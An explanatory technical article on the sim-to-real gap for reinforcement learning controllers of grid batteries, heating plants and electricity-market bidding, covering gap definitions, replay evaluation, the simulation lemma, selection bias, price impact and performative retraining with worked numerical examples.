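# Why reinforcement learning policies trained in energy simulators underperform in real plants and electricity markets

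## Background: learned controllers, simulators and electricity markets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Researchers use it to build controllers for batteries, heating plants and power grids, and agents that bid in electricity markets. Nearly all of these programs learn in a simulator, meaning a computer model of the plant, grid or market, and they may perform worse outside it. Engineers call the difference the sim-to-real gap, but they use that term for at least three quantities, and a controller can do well by one of these measures while another shows it losing its owner money.

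The running example here is a grid battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is dear.

### Policy, state and reward

Ponse, Kleuker and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Energy*, describe the setting as an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a reward, a number that rates the result. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. For the battery, the state includes the stored energy, the hour and the current price. The actions are to charge, wait or discharge, and the reward is the money earned or spent during the step.

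*Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its battery model from a handful of ingredients: stored energy, limits on capacity and power, an efficiency for charging and another for discharging, and a path of prices. If $u^+$ is the charging power, $u^-$ the discharging power, $\eta_c$ and $\eta_d$ the two efficiencies and $c_t$ the price, then over a step of length $\Delta t$

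$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \left(\eta_c u_t^+ - \frac{u_t^-}{\eta_d}\right)\Delta t, \qquad r_t = -c_t\,(u_t^+ - u_t^-)\,\Delta t.$$

Suppose the battery holds 10 MWh, charges at up to 5 MW and has an efficiency of 95% each way. At night it buys 10 MWh over two hours at €40 per MWh, which costs €400 and leaves 9.5 MWh in store. In the evening it delivers 9.025 MWh at €120 and takes in €1,083, so the day's profit is €683. Note that the first reward in this sequence is minus €400. An agent that looked only one step ahead would never charge at all, which is why reinforcement learning maximises the return, the expected sum of rewards over time:

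$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards a little less weight.

This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, the reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Stored energy satisfies this condition easily. The price alone does not, because €120 at seven in the evening may be the day's peak or a step on the way to €400. Designers therefore include more information in the state. Lepak and Wawrzyński (2023), in *On-line reinforcement learning for optimization of real-life energy trading strategy*, give their trading agent the weekday, the month, the current day's prices, weather forecasts and the storage level.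 Researchers mostly choose such lists by hand, according to *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

A reinforcement learning agent begins with a poor policy and repeatedly tries actions, some at random, while an algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the return for every pair of state and action and prefers the action with the highest estimate; its "deep" versions store the estimates in a neural network. *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025) applies Q-learning to a battery. The battery's behaviour must still be specified by hand, but the paper notes that the method needs no explicit model of prices, since it can learn from past or simulated price paths.

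### Why training happens in simulators

Random actions can do harm when a controller learns in a real system. A battery that explores in the live market will sometimes buy at the evening peak and sell at three in the morning, losing its owner money, and a heating controller that experiments in January can leave people cold. Lepak and Wawrzyński rule out trial and error in the real market as too costly. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* that learning mostly stays inside simulators because real data are limited and the consequences of a harmful action can be unbearable.

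Learning in a real market can also take too long. A bidder in a daily auction gets 365 trials a year, so an agent that needed 100,000 trials would take about 274 years to train. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) write in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that good simulators can produce millions to billions of samples in a short time.

The systems that most need a simulator often lack a good one. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) finds that the same conditions recur across applications: the real system is slow or expensive to run, has strict safety limits, changes over time, and rarely has a good simulator. Training on a poor simulator does more harm than adding noise to the result, because the learning algorithm searches for high scores and errors in the model can produce them. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout,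 Xing and colleagues (2025) warn that a policy may perform very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies.

A small error in the simulator can teach the battery's policy to lose money. Suppose the programmer left out the battery's losses. In that simulator, buying 10 MWh at €50 and selling 10 MWh at €52 earns €20, so the policy will learn to make this trade whenever it can. The real battery delivers only 9.025 MWh, which sells for €469, so each trade loses €31. With these losses, the selling price has to exceed the buying price by about 11% before a trade makes a profit.

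### The markets a battery trades in

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from moment to moment. The system operator keeps them matched, and in many places it also runs the balancing or real-time market. Most trading takes place earlier. *Electricity Balancing in Europe* (2018), an overview by ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, describes a day-ahead market, followed by an intraday market, balancing close to real time and financial settlement. Other regions arrange this differently, but the European sequence is enough to follow the cases in later sections.

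The day-ahead market is an auction. On the exchange EPEX SPOT, it takes place once a day, bidders cannot see each other's orders, and the order book closes at noon on the day before delivery (EPEX SPOT, 2024). Bidders specify a volume, a price and a delivery period for each bid. The exchange computes one market price for each period and accepts buyers who offered at least that price and sellers who asked no more than that. They all trade at the market price. The periods used to be hours in most of Europe. Since the delivery day of 1 October 2025, they have been quarter-hours across the coupled European market (SDAC, 2025), so a day now has 96 prices instead of 24. Anyone who trains a policy on older prices has to reconcile the two formats.

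Intraday trading lets participants correct their positions when a forecast changes. It is continuous, meaning that a trade happens whenever a buyer and a seller agree, so there is no single price. In Germany, it runs until 30 minutes before delivery, or until five minutes before within one grid operator's control area, according to SMARD, the German regulator's market-data site.

After that, any remaining deviation becomes an imbalance. Every producer, consumer or trader belongs to the portfolio of a "balance responsible party", which pays or receives the imbalance price for the difference between the energy it traded and the energy it physically fed in or took out. The system operator derives this price mainly from what it paid for balancing energy in the same period. EU rules require system operators to settle imbalances for each 15-minute period, as EPEX SPOT's *15-minute products in Market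 Coupling* explains. Suppose the battery's owner sells 1.25 MWh for one evening quarter-hour at €120/MWh, but the battery turns out to be empty. The owner receives €150 for the sale but owes €375 if the imbalance price is €300/MWh, so the error about stored energy leads to a loss of €225.

Parties can also profit from deviating. The Dutch-German operator TenneT publishes imbalance prices in real time, and its *Electricity market* describes passive balancing, in which parties may deliberately increase their imbalance when this helps the system and earns them money. This is an obvious opportunity for a fast battery, but the price depends on what the operator and the other batteries do in the same few minutes.

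### Rules and model predictive control

A learned policy has to replace an existing control method. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) names rule-based control and model predictive control (MPC) as the traditional ways of supervising heating and ventilation in buildings. The same two methods are traditionally used to control batteries.

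Rule-based control uses thresholds and timetables set by a person. The simplest case in Mason and Grijalva's *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (2019) is the thermostat, which switches heating on when the room temperature crosses a chosen value. For storage, Lepak and Wawrzyński test a timing rule that buys in the four hourly slots from midnight to 3 am and sells in those from 5 to 8 pm. The rule has two adjustable coefficients, which set the volumes according to how full the store is, whereas the learned policy in the same study chooses 96 numbers a day.

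MPC uses an explicit model while it operates. For the battery it works like this:

1. Measure the stored energy and forecast prices for, say, the next 24 hours.
2. Compute the charging plan with the highest profit over those hours, within the battery's limits.
3. Carry out the first step of the plan and discard the rest.
4. Repeat with a new measurement and a new forecast.

With known prices and the battery equation above, the second step is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. MPC also suffers from bad models and bad forecasts, but an engineer who finds a wrong efficiency in an MPC model can correct the number. A learned policy usually needs retraining, because its weights were trained with the old value.

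The choice of baseline can make a policy look better than it is. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (2026), a teaching paper, trains a battery agent that cuts the day's cost to $180.19, 17% less than the $216.34 under a simple charge-and-discharge rule. But the cost with no battery is $191.58, so the rule is worse than doing nothing, and the agent saves 5.9% compared with an idle battery. The agent was also trained and tested on the same synthetic day, so the paper claims only that the code works.

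### Three meanings of the gap

The most common definition is a drop in score. Da and colleagues take any measure of performance, apply it identically in the simulator and in reality, and subtract:

$$\text{drop} = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute value of this difference the performance gap. They use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments themselves, which exists whether or not anyone runs a policy in them. The performance gap indicates how far to trust the simulator's profit forecast, but minimizing it is not a useful goal on its own, because a battery that never trades earns nothing in either environment and therefore has a gap of zero.

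Hu and colleagues measure how far the policy falls short of the best that anyone could do in the real system:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{\pi}(\Theta^*) - V^*(\Theta^*).$$

Here $\Theta^*$ is the parameters of the real system, $V^{\pi}$ is the expected cost under the policy and $V^*$ is the lowest achievable cost. Since $V$ is a cost, the gap is never negative; for profits the order reverses and the gap becomes $J^*_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$. The formula does not include the simulator's score. This definition is useful in theory, but an owner can seldom compute the gap because nobody knows the optimum of a real plant or market. For past days, one can solve the linear program with the recorded prices to find the profit of a trader with perfect foresight. No live trader has perfect foresight, so the shortfall from this profit overstates the gap.

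What an owner needs to know is whether to switch off the old controller. Write $b$ for this baseline. The policy's advantage is $J(\pi) - J(b)$, and the advantage it loses on leaving the simulator is

$$\left[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(b)\right] - \left[J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(b)\right].$$

The second bracket determines the outcome. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) call a policy safe if this bracket is guaranteed not to be negative. They point out that the optimal policy of an inaccurate simulator has no such guarantee.

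Some invented figures, in thousands of euros a year, show how the three measures come apart. The best achievable real profit is 110.

| | Simulator | Real battery | Drop | Distance from real optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 100 | 88 | 12 | 22 |
| Timing rule | 92 | 90 | 2 | 20 |
| Policy's advantage over the rule | +8 | −2 | | |

The policy's advantage over the timetable rule has fallen by 10 and it now earns less than the rule, even though keeping 88% of its score looks like a successful transfer. If a bad year had instead cut the policy to 60 and the rule to 45, the policy would have lost 40% of its score but nearly doubled its lead.

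Rearranging the terms shows that the lost advantage equals the policy's drop minus the baseline's drop. The policy's drop will probably be larger, for two reasons. First, training selected the policy for its score in a simulator that contains errors, while nobody tuned the baseline timetable to that simulator so closely. Second, Petrik and colleagues add that the data behind a model often come from running the baseline, so the model tends to be most accurate in the situations that the old controller visits. A new policy earns its extra profit in other situations, where the model tends to be less accurate.

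### From robots to energy

The term "reality gap" comes from robotics, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces it to work by Jakobi and colleagues in 1995. In that field the difficulty is mostly physical. Aljalbout and colleagues list joints that flex, surfaces that slip, sensors that lag and contact forces that simulators simplify to run fast. They also list the robot's battery, because its voltage drops under load and with age, and few simulators include this.

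A grid battery that trades energy is easier to describe. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) represents its whole state as one number, the charge. Ageing and temperature complicate this, but prices and weather are harder to simulate. Lepak and Wawrzyński therefore separate the controllable part of the state from the uncontrollable part. They calculate the storage level, which is controllable, with a known formula, and replay recorded prices and weather instead of modelling them. Replaying records can be a fair test as long as the trader is a price taker, too small for its own bids to move the price. It does not show how the policy will perform when later prices behave differently, for instance when they turn negative more often or spike in a supply crisis.

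The price-taker assumption holds only while the batteries are small relative to the market. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* replaces the single 50 MW battery in a test system with 48 copies, 2.4 GW in all, which is roughly the usual swing in the system's demand. When that many batteries charge at night, they raise the night price, and each one's profit depends on what the others have learned. Prices recorded before the batteries were added reflect neither effect.

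Heating plants and large buildings are closer to the robot because their pipes, boilers and rooms react to the controller, although the weather does not. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that the number of zones and subsystems in a commercial building makes it demanding to model. The simplest usable model treats a whole zone as one store of heat behind one layer of insulation, and a policy trained on it gets no practice with sticking valves or open windows.

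## Theory: when a simulator's verdict carries over

A simulator can score a battery's policy correctly without any model of prices or weather, provided that the policy does not influence them. Lepak and Wawrzyński state this condition formally. With $s^u$ for the uncontrollable part of the state and $s^c$ for the controllable part, they assume that

$$s^u_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s^u_t), \qquad s^c_{t+1} = f(s^c_t, a_t, s^u_t, s^u_{t+1}).$$

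Here $P$ is an unknown probability law that stays the same over time, $a_t$ is the action, and $f$ is a function the designer knows, such as the storage equation for a battery. They conclude that replaying a record of $s^u$ while computing $s^c$ with $f$ gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's real performance.

### The replay argument

The conclusion takes only a few lines to derive. Write $\xi$ for a whole path of uncontrollable states, say a year of prices and weather, and $G(\pi, \xi)$ for the profit that policy $\pi$ makes along that path. Anyone who has the path and knows $f$ can compute $G$. The expected real profit is the average of $G$ over all the paths that could occur:

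$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\xi} \Pr(\xi)\, G(\pi, \xi).$$

The policy appears in $G$ but not in $\Pr(\xi)$, because the battery's actions don't change the odds of a cold week or an expensive evening. The recorded year is therefore one draw from $\Pr$, whoever was trading at the time. The profit $G$ that a policy would have made in that year has the expected value $J(\pi)$, even if nobody has ever run the policy. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version in which the next uncontrollable state may depend on the whole past. Its largest application is assigning a cloud provider's virtual machines to servers, where the choice of server for one request does not directly affect later requests.

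A heating plant does not satisfy the assumption. Room temperatures recorded under an old thermostat depend on what that thermostat did, so the probability of a path becomes $\Pr(\xi \mid \pi)$, and the record is drawn from the old thermostat's distribution rather than the new policy's. The designer can still replay the weather, which the controller doesn't affect, but needs a model to predict how the building responds.

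An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose a battery's daily profit has a standard deviation of €600. If the days were independent, a year's average would have a standard error of $600/\sqrt{365}$, or about €31 a day. Replay can compare two policies more precisely, because both can run on the same record. If their daily profits have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them has a standard deviation of €190, and its average over a year has a standard error of €10. Testing each policy on a separate year would give a standard error of €44. Sinclair and colleagues recommend paired comparisons for the same reason. Replay therefore estimates a policy's advantage over a baseline, which matters most to the owner, more precisely than it estimates the policy's profit.

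The split also reduces the amount of data needed for learning. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) bounds a learning algorithm's regret, or its total shortfall from the best policy during training. The leading term of the standard bound contains the square root of the number of uncontrollable states times the number of controllable states times the number of actions. When $f$ is known, the numbers of controllable states and actions no longer affect this term, except through logarithms. For a battery with 100 charge levels and 10 possible actions, that divides the leading term by about 32.

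### What the argument rests on

The replay argument holds only if the agent is a price taker, $f$ is exact, the process is stationary, and the test record was not used to choose the policy.

If the battery is large enough to move prices, $\Pr(\xi)$ again depends on the policy, and a longer record does not help. The assumption that the policy does not affect $\Pr(\xi)$ is usually an approximation. Maran and colleagues' second example is a reservoir whose operator controls the outflow while nature sets the inflow. Evaporation depends on the water level, which the operator controls, but they neglect this for reservoirs with steep walls and large tributaries. A battery owner similarly has to judge whether the battery is small enough relative to the market to neglect its effect on prices.

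An error in $f$ adds a separate bias. The battery from the background section buys 10 MWh at €40, sells at €120 and makes €683 a day with 95% efficiency each way. If the true figure is 93%, it delivers 8.649 MWh and makes €638. The replay overstates the profit by €45 every day, and adding ten more years of prices would not reduce this error.

The same holds for the reward function. In Lepak and Wawrzyński's simulator, a trader who runs short buys at double the market price, and one with a surplus sells at half that price. This rule gives the agent a reason to plan its bids, but a real trader pays the imbalance price, which does not follow this formula. Their claim of an unbiased estimate therefore does not cover the cost of unplanned trades.

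A known $f$ and a known reward also remove the need for experiments. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that always take the action that currently looks best. When only the uncontrollable process is unknown, the regret of such an algorithm grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average shortfall per episode tends to zero. On a simulated storage problem with prices as the uncontrollable state, one such algorithm does better than a version that deliberately explores. But the paper also proves that if $f$ or the reward is unknown, every such algorithm has some problem on which its shortfall never shrinks. This could happen with a battery if the initial model wrongly assigns heavy losses to fast charging, because the policy would never charge fast and so never collect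 the data needed to correct the model.

Stationarity fails when the market changes. If the evening price in the example falls from €120 to €90, the same trade earns €412 instead of €683. The replay's figure was correct for the recorded period, but the record contains no sign of the change. Designers can at least test on a later period than the one they trained on. Lepak and Wawrzyński train on 2016 to the third quarter of 2018, use the fourth quarter to choose among versions of the policy, and test on 2019. This shows whether the policy still works in the following year, but not whether it would work in a crisis that began in 2021.

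The formula implies that a policy must be tested on a record that was not used to train it. $G(\pi,\xi)$ is an unbiased estimate of $J(\pi)$ when the policy is chosen without using $\xi$. Training chooses the policy using $\xi$, so the score on the training record is too high. A later part of this section calculates by how much.

### How far a small model error can spread

Many simulators generate prices, temperatures or power flows from a model instead of replaying recorded data, so their transition probabilities are wrong to some degree. In 2002, Kearns and Singh introduced a bound on the resulting error in a policy's estimated value, now called the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the lemma and then tightens the bound.

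Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the expected reward. Let $\epsilon_P$ be the largest L1 error in the transition probabilities, which one gets by adding up the absolute errors over all possible next states. An $\epsilon_P$ of 0.01 means that at worst the simulator puts 0.5% of the probability in the wrong place, since each misplaced bit counts once where it is missing and once where it is in excess. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then for every policy and every starting state

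$$\left|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \epsilon_P R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To see where this comes from, call the largest error in value $D$ and follow one step. The reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$. At most $\epsilon_P/2$ of the probability goes to a wrong state, and two states can differ in value by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. At the next state, there is again an error of at most $D$. Everything after the first reward is discounted by $\gamma$, so

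$$D \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D,$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon_R = 0$, no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and the bound on the error is 49.5. A simulator that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step could therefore give a policy value that is wrong by about half the maximum.

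Part of this is slack in the proof. The recursion lets the simulator misplace a fresh 0.5% at every step, even after the misplaced shares add up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-\epsilon_P/2)^t$. For $R_{\max}=1$ this yields

$$\left|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P/2)}.$$

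The table evaluates both bounds for $\epsilon_P = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_R = 0$.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

The two bounds nearly agree when the horizon is short. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the original bound exceeds the highest possible value, so it is uninformative. For a battery with quarter-hour steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a horizon of about 100 steps, or 25 hours.

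The tighter bound cannot be improved, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. The real system earns 1 at every step forever, for a discounted value of 100. In the simulator, each step has a 0.5% chance of leading to a state that earns nothing and has no exit, so the value falls to 66.9. A battery simulator would have this flaw if it included permanent breakdowns that never occur in reality.

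If the bad state instead lasts for a single step before the system recovers, the simulated value is 99.5, although $\epsilon_P$ is still 0.01. So the same size of model error can change the value by 33 points or by half a point, depending on whether its effects persist. An error in the odds for tonight's price mostly stops mattering after tonight, whereas an error about battery ageing adds up for years. The lemma doesn't account for this difference, so a small bound guarantees a small gap between simulated and real value, but a large bound is no evidence that the policy will fail.

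The lemma limits how much a single policy's score can drop between the simulator and the real system. Lobel and Parr show that the simulator's optimal policy falls short of the best possible real score by at most twice that limit. In the simulator, this policy scores at least as well as the policy that is best in reality, so it can do worse in reality only if the simulator gives the wrong score for one or both policies.

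Comparing a policy with a baseline also involves two policies, so the policy's advantage can shrink by at most twice the bound. Suppose a policy beats the old controller by 8 points out of 100 in the simulator. To guarantee that it also wins in reality, the bound must be below 4, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ requires an $\epsilon_P$ below about 0.0008. Nobody can verify that for an electricity market, because $\epsilon_P$ is the error in the worst combination of season, hour, weather and price, and a year has only 35,040 quarter-hours spread over all of these combinations.

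*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version of the lemma that uses the average error in the situations the data cover. This error is much easier to measure, but the bound has an additional term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. The term stays small if the new policy is a cautious change to the old controller, but not if it trades at hours when nobody traded before.

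### Price impact

A model error does its worst when it changes which policy looks best. Price impact is an example, and some invented numbers are enough to show it. A battery without losses buys at €40 per MWh and sells at €100, and each MWh it trades moves each price by €1 against it. If it trades $q$ MWh, it buys at $40+q$ and sells at $100-q$, so its profit is

$$q\left[(100-q)-(40+q)\right] = q(60-2q).$$

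The derivative $60-4q$ is zero at $q = 15$. The battery then buys at €55, sells at €85 and earns €450. At 30 MWh the two prices are equal and the profit is zero.

An owner who believes the battery is a price taker calculates a profit of $60q$. This always increases with $q$, so the owner uses the full capacity. If that capacity is 50 MWh, the owner expects to earn €3,000, but the battery buys at €90, sells at €50 and loses €2,000.

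Replaying recorded prices would confirm the €3,000, and a longer record would confirm it more firmly. The replay would also wrongly rank 50 MWh above 15 MWh. The error is harmless for a small battery, since at 1 MWh the owner expects €60 and gets €58. The impact per MWh is therefore worth estimating before trusting a replay. The section on reacting markets covers what researchers have observed.

Replay can be corrected if the impact follows a known formula. Maran and colleagues cite work by Almgren and Chriss on selling large blocks of shares, which shows that under mild assumptions the impact can be moved into the reward. The recorded price path then stays unchanged, and the trader pays a charge that depends on volume, which is $2q^2$ in the example. This correction is accurate only if the formula is, and a replay of historical prices cannot test the formula.

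### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a team trains 100 equally good policies and scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The average of the 100 scores is about right, but the highest is too high because the team is selecting for lucky errors. On average, it exceeds the policy's true performance by about 2.5σ. The excess is about 1.5σ with ten policies and 3.2σ with a thousand.

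For the battery with a daily standard deviation of €600, σ for yearly profit is about €11,500, so the winner would look about €29,000 better than it is. Testing all the policies on the same record greatly reduces this overestimate, because a volatile year raises every score together and does not affect the ranking. If the scores have a correlation of 0.95, the overestimate falls to about €6,400.

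Testing the selected policy on fresh data removes the bias, because its luck on the earlier data doesn't affect its new score. Sinclair and colleagues note that designers can tune safely on held-out records when the part of the system treated as uncontrollable really is. Lepak and Wawrzyński's procedure shows why a fresh test is needed. They train for 4.5 million steps and evaluate every 9,000, which makes 500 evaluations on a single 90-day interval, and they keep the version with the highest score. Selection inflates that score, so they report the profit for 2019 instead. But they also compare four training set-ups on the 2019 data and put the best one forward, so the 2019 result still reflects a little selection.

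A similar bias arises from uncertainty about the simulator's parameters. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls it simulation optimisation bias and shows that it is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] \ge \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters and $\hat{J}_n$ is its average score over $n$ sampled versions of the simulator. The inequality holds even if the errors in the simulator's parameters average to zero. Suppose a trade really earns nothing, but an uncertain efficiency estimate puts its profit at +€10 or −€10 with equal probability. The policy makes the trade in the first case, for a simulated profit of €10, and stays idle in the second, for a profit of zero. Simulated profit therefore averages €5 while real profit is zero, because the optimised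 policy trades only when the error is favourable.

Training also searches for errors much more thoroughly than picking from a list of 100 candidates would. Suppose a simulator is exact in 99 situations out of 100 and overstates profit by €20 per step in the other. A test of its average accuracy would barely detect the fault, and a policy that spent equal time in each situation would score only 20 cents too high per step. An optimised policy steers towards the faulty situation, and if it can stay there, its score is €20 too high per step.

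*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) reports that roboticists already suspected by 2010 that the controllers with the highest simulated scores often rely on the effects the simulator reproduces worst. Some of them responded by optimising both the simulated score and an estimate of how well each controller transfers, which requires some trials on the real robot. An energy engineer without access to the plant can still examine how the policy makes its simulated profit. If most of it comes from hundreds of tiny trades a week, for example, the model's efficiency and wear figures are worth checking.

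### Measurements and forecasts

The analysis so far assumes that the policy observes the true state, but a real controller works with measurements and forecasts. Lepak and Wawrzyński's agent bids at 10:30 a.m. for the following day, so it has to estimate how much energy the battery will hold at midnight. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends bounds like the simulation lemma's to cover errors in the simulated observations as well as in rewards and transitions.

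A policy's observations may leave out relevant facts, a problem engineers call partial observability. For example, two rooms can both be at 20°C while one has warm walls and the other cold ones, and the room with cold walls needs more heat. A policy that receives only the current air temperature has to treat them alike. With a record of the past few hours, it could tell them apart by how quickly each room cooled, but it learns to do so only if the simulator includes the walls.

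Even a replayed record can contain observations that no controller would have had. Lepak and Wawrzyński found no public archive of Polish weather forecasts, so they made their own by adding random drift to the actual weather, with a standard deviation of 2°C for temperature after 24 hours. But day-ahead prices come from bids that traders made using real forecasts. If those forecasts missed a storm, the price did not reflect it, while the artificial forecast for that day still includes it, with some noise. The policy therefore learns a relation between forecast and price that differs from the live one. Without an archive of forecasts as issued, it is hard to say which way this biases the result, since real forecasts may well predict the day-ahead price better than artificial ones do.

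### When deployment changes the data

Retraining a policy on newer prices may not fix it if its own trades affect those prices. For example, the owner of the 50 MWh battery with price impact might retrain its policy every month on the latest prices while still treating the battery as a price taker. The first policy trades 50 MWh. That month's data show a buying price of €90 and a selling price of €50, so the next policy does not trade. Prices then return to €40 and €100, and the third policy trades 50 MWh again. Each policy is wrong for the market it enters because it is optimal for the previous month's prices, which change when the battery starts or stops trading.

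Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term *performative prediction* for problems in which a forecast changes what it predicts. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to policies by letting rewards and transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. A performatively stable policy is optimal for the environment it brings about, so retraining there gives no reason to change it. A performatively optimal policy has the highest value once the environment has responded.

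A stable policy can be far from the optimal one. In the battery example, trading 30 MWh is stable because it closes the price gap completely, so an owner who takes the resulting prices as given cannot gain by trading more or less. But it earns nothing, while the performatively optimal 15 MWh earns €450. An owner who keeps retraining until the policy stops changing may therefore end up with a bad one.

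Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty on extreme behaviour. A similar penalty stabilises the battery's policy. If training subtracts $\tfrac{3}{2}x^2$ from the profit of trading $x$ MWh, the retrained volume is $(60-2q)/3$, where $q$ is the volume traded in the previous month. The policy trades 20 MWh, then 6.7, 15.6 and 9.6, and approaches 12, where it earns €432. This is close to €450 only by luck. A penalty of $5x^2$ would lead to 5 MWh and €250, and one below $x^2$ would make the swings grow.

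An operator cannot use their theorem to set the size of the penalty, because its threshold contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 100 million at $\gamma = 0.99$. Their experiments also use a small grid world with two agents. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) relax part of the set-up in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*. They let the environment adjust over several deployments, which is closer to a market where rivals take weeks to notice a new battery. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the earlier retraining methods for reaching only stable policies and aims for the optimal one.

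These effects need a different remedy from an ordinary change in the market. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) distinguishes shifts that the policy causes from those that would have occurred anyway. Newer data help when a new gas plant lowers evening prices, but when the battery itself lowers them, the owner needs to know how its trades affect prices, which only records with varying traded volumes can show.

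### A guarantee and its condition

A designer who does not know the real parameters can train a policy on many versions of the simulator. This method, called domain randomisation, draws a new version for each run, with a different efficiency, delay or price response. Hu and colleagues object that the main result of a 2021 analysis of the method by Chen and colleagues requires a good chance of drawing a simulator very close to reality, a condition that rarely holds when the parameters vary continuously.

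Their own guarantee is for robust adversarial training. The designer specifies a set $\mathscr{E}$ of possible systems and looks for the policy whose worst shortfall across the set is smallest:

$$\pi_{\text{RT}} = \arg\min_\pi \max_{\Theta\in\mathscr{E}} \left[V^\pi(\Theta)-V^*(\Theta)\right].$$

$V$ is a cost, and the shortfall is the distance from the real optimum, as defined in the background section. Hu and colleagues prove that over a task of $H$ steps the shortfall is at most of the order $\sqrt{\delta_{\mathscr{E}} H}$, where $\delta_{\mathscr{E}}$ measures the complexity of the set. If the task is four times as long, the bound on the total shortfall doubles, so the bound per step halves. The proof covers partial observation, but only for stable linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. A heating loop near its normal temperature may come close to meeting these conditions,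 but a market with price spikes does not.

The shortfall per step can shrink because the policy uses its history to work out which system it is in. Suppose the 50 MWh battery faces either a market where prices do not react to its trades or one where each MWh traded moves the price by €1/MWh. A policy that must choose a single volume for all days minimises its worst-case shortfall by trading 35.7 MWh, which leaves it €858 below the optimum every day in either market. A policy with a memory can trade 35.7 MWh on the first day, see whether the prices moved, and trade the right volume from then on, so it loses the €858 only once. If prices are noisy, identifying the market takes longer, and the total shortfall keeps growing with the length of the task, but less than proportionally.

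*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proposes moving more of this learning into the real system. It assumes that a policy trained for the task in an imprecise simulator will probably fail, so it instead uses the simulator to train policies that explore well. These policies collect real data, which the algorithm uses to learn a new policy. The algorithm then returns either the new policy or the one trained for the task in the simulator, whichever has the higher estimated value. For a battery, the exploratory trades cost money, so the method suits owners who can afford a trial period.

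Hu and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the real system is in the set $\mathscr{E}$. Suppose that prices move by €2 per MWh traded, a case the designer left out. The policy with a memory observes a stronger reaction than either of its two markets allows, so it acts as if it were in the closer one and trades 15 MWh a day. Its daily profit is $15 \times (60 - 4 \times 15) = 0$, while trading 7.5 MWh would have earned €225. This shortfall recurs every day, however long the policy runs. The designer could add the missing market to the set, but would first have to recognise that such a market is possible.

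## Experiments that train in one simulator and test in another

Researchers without access to a plant or market can study the effect of a faulty simulator by using a second simulator in place of the real system. They train a policy in the first simulator, change something such as the battery's efficiency, the building's insulation or the length of a time step, and then run the policy in the changed version without retraining it. Because they made the change themselves, they know its size, and they can increase it until the policy performs worse than a simple rule.

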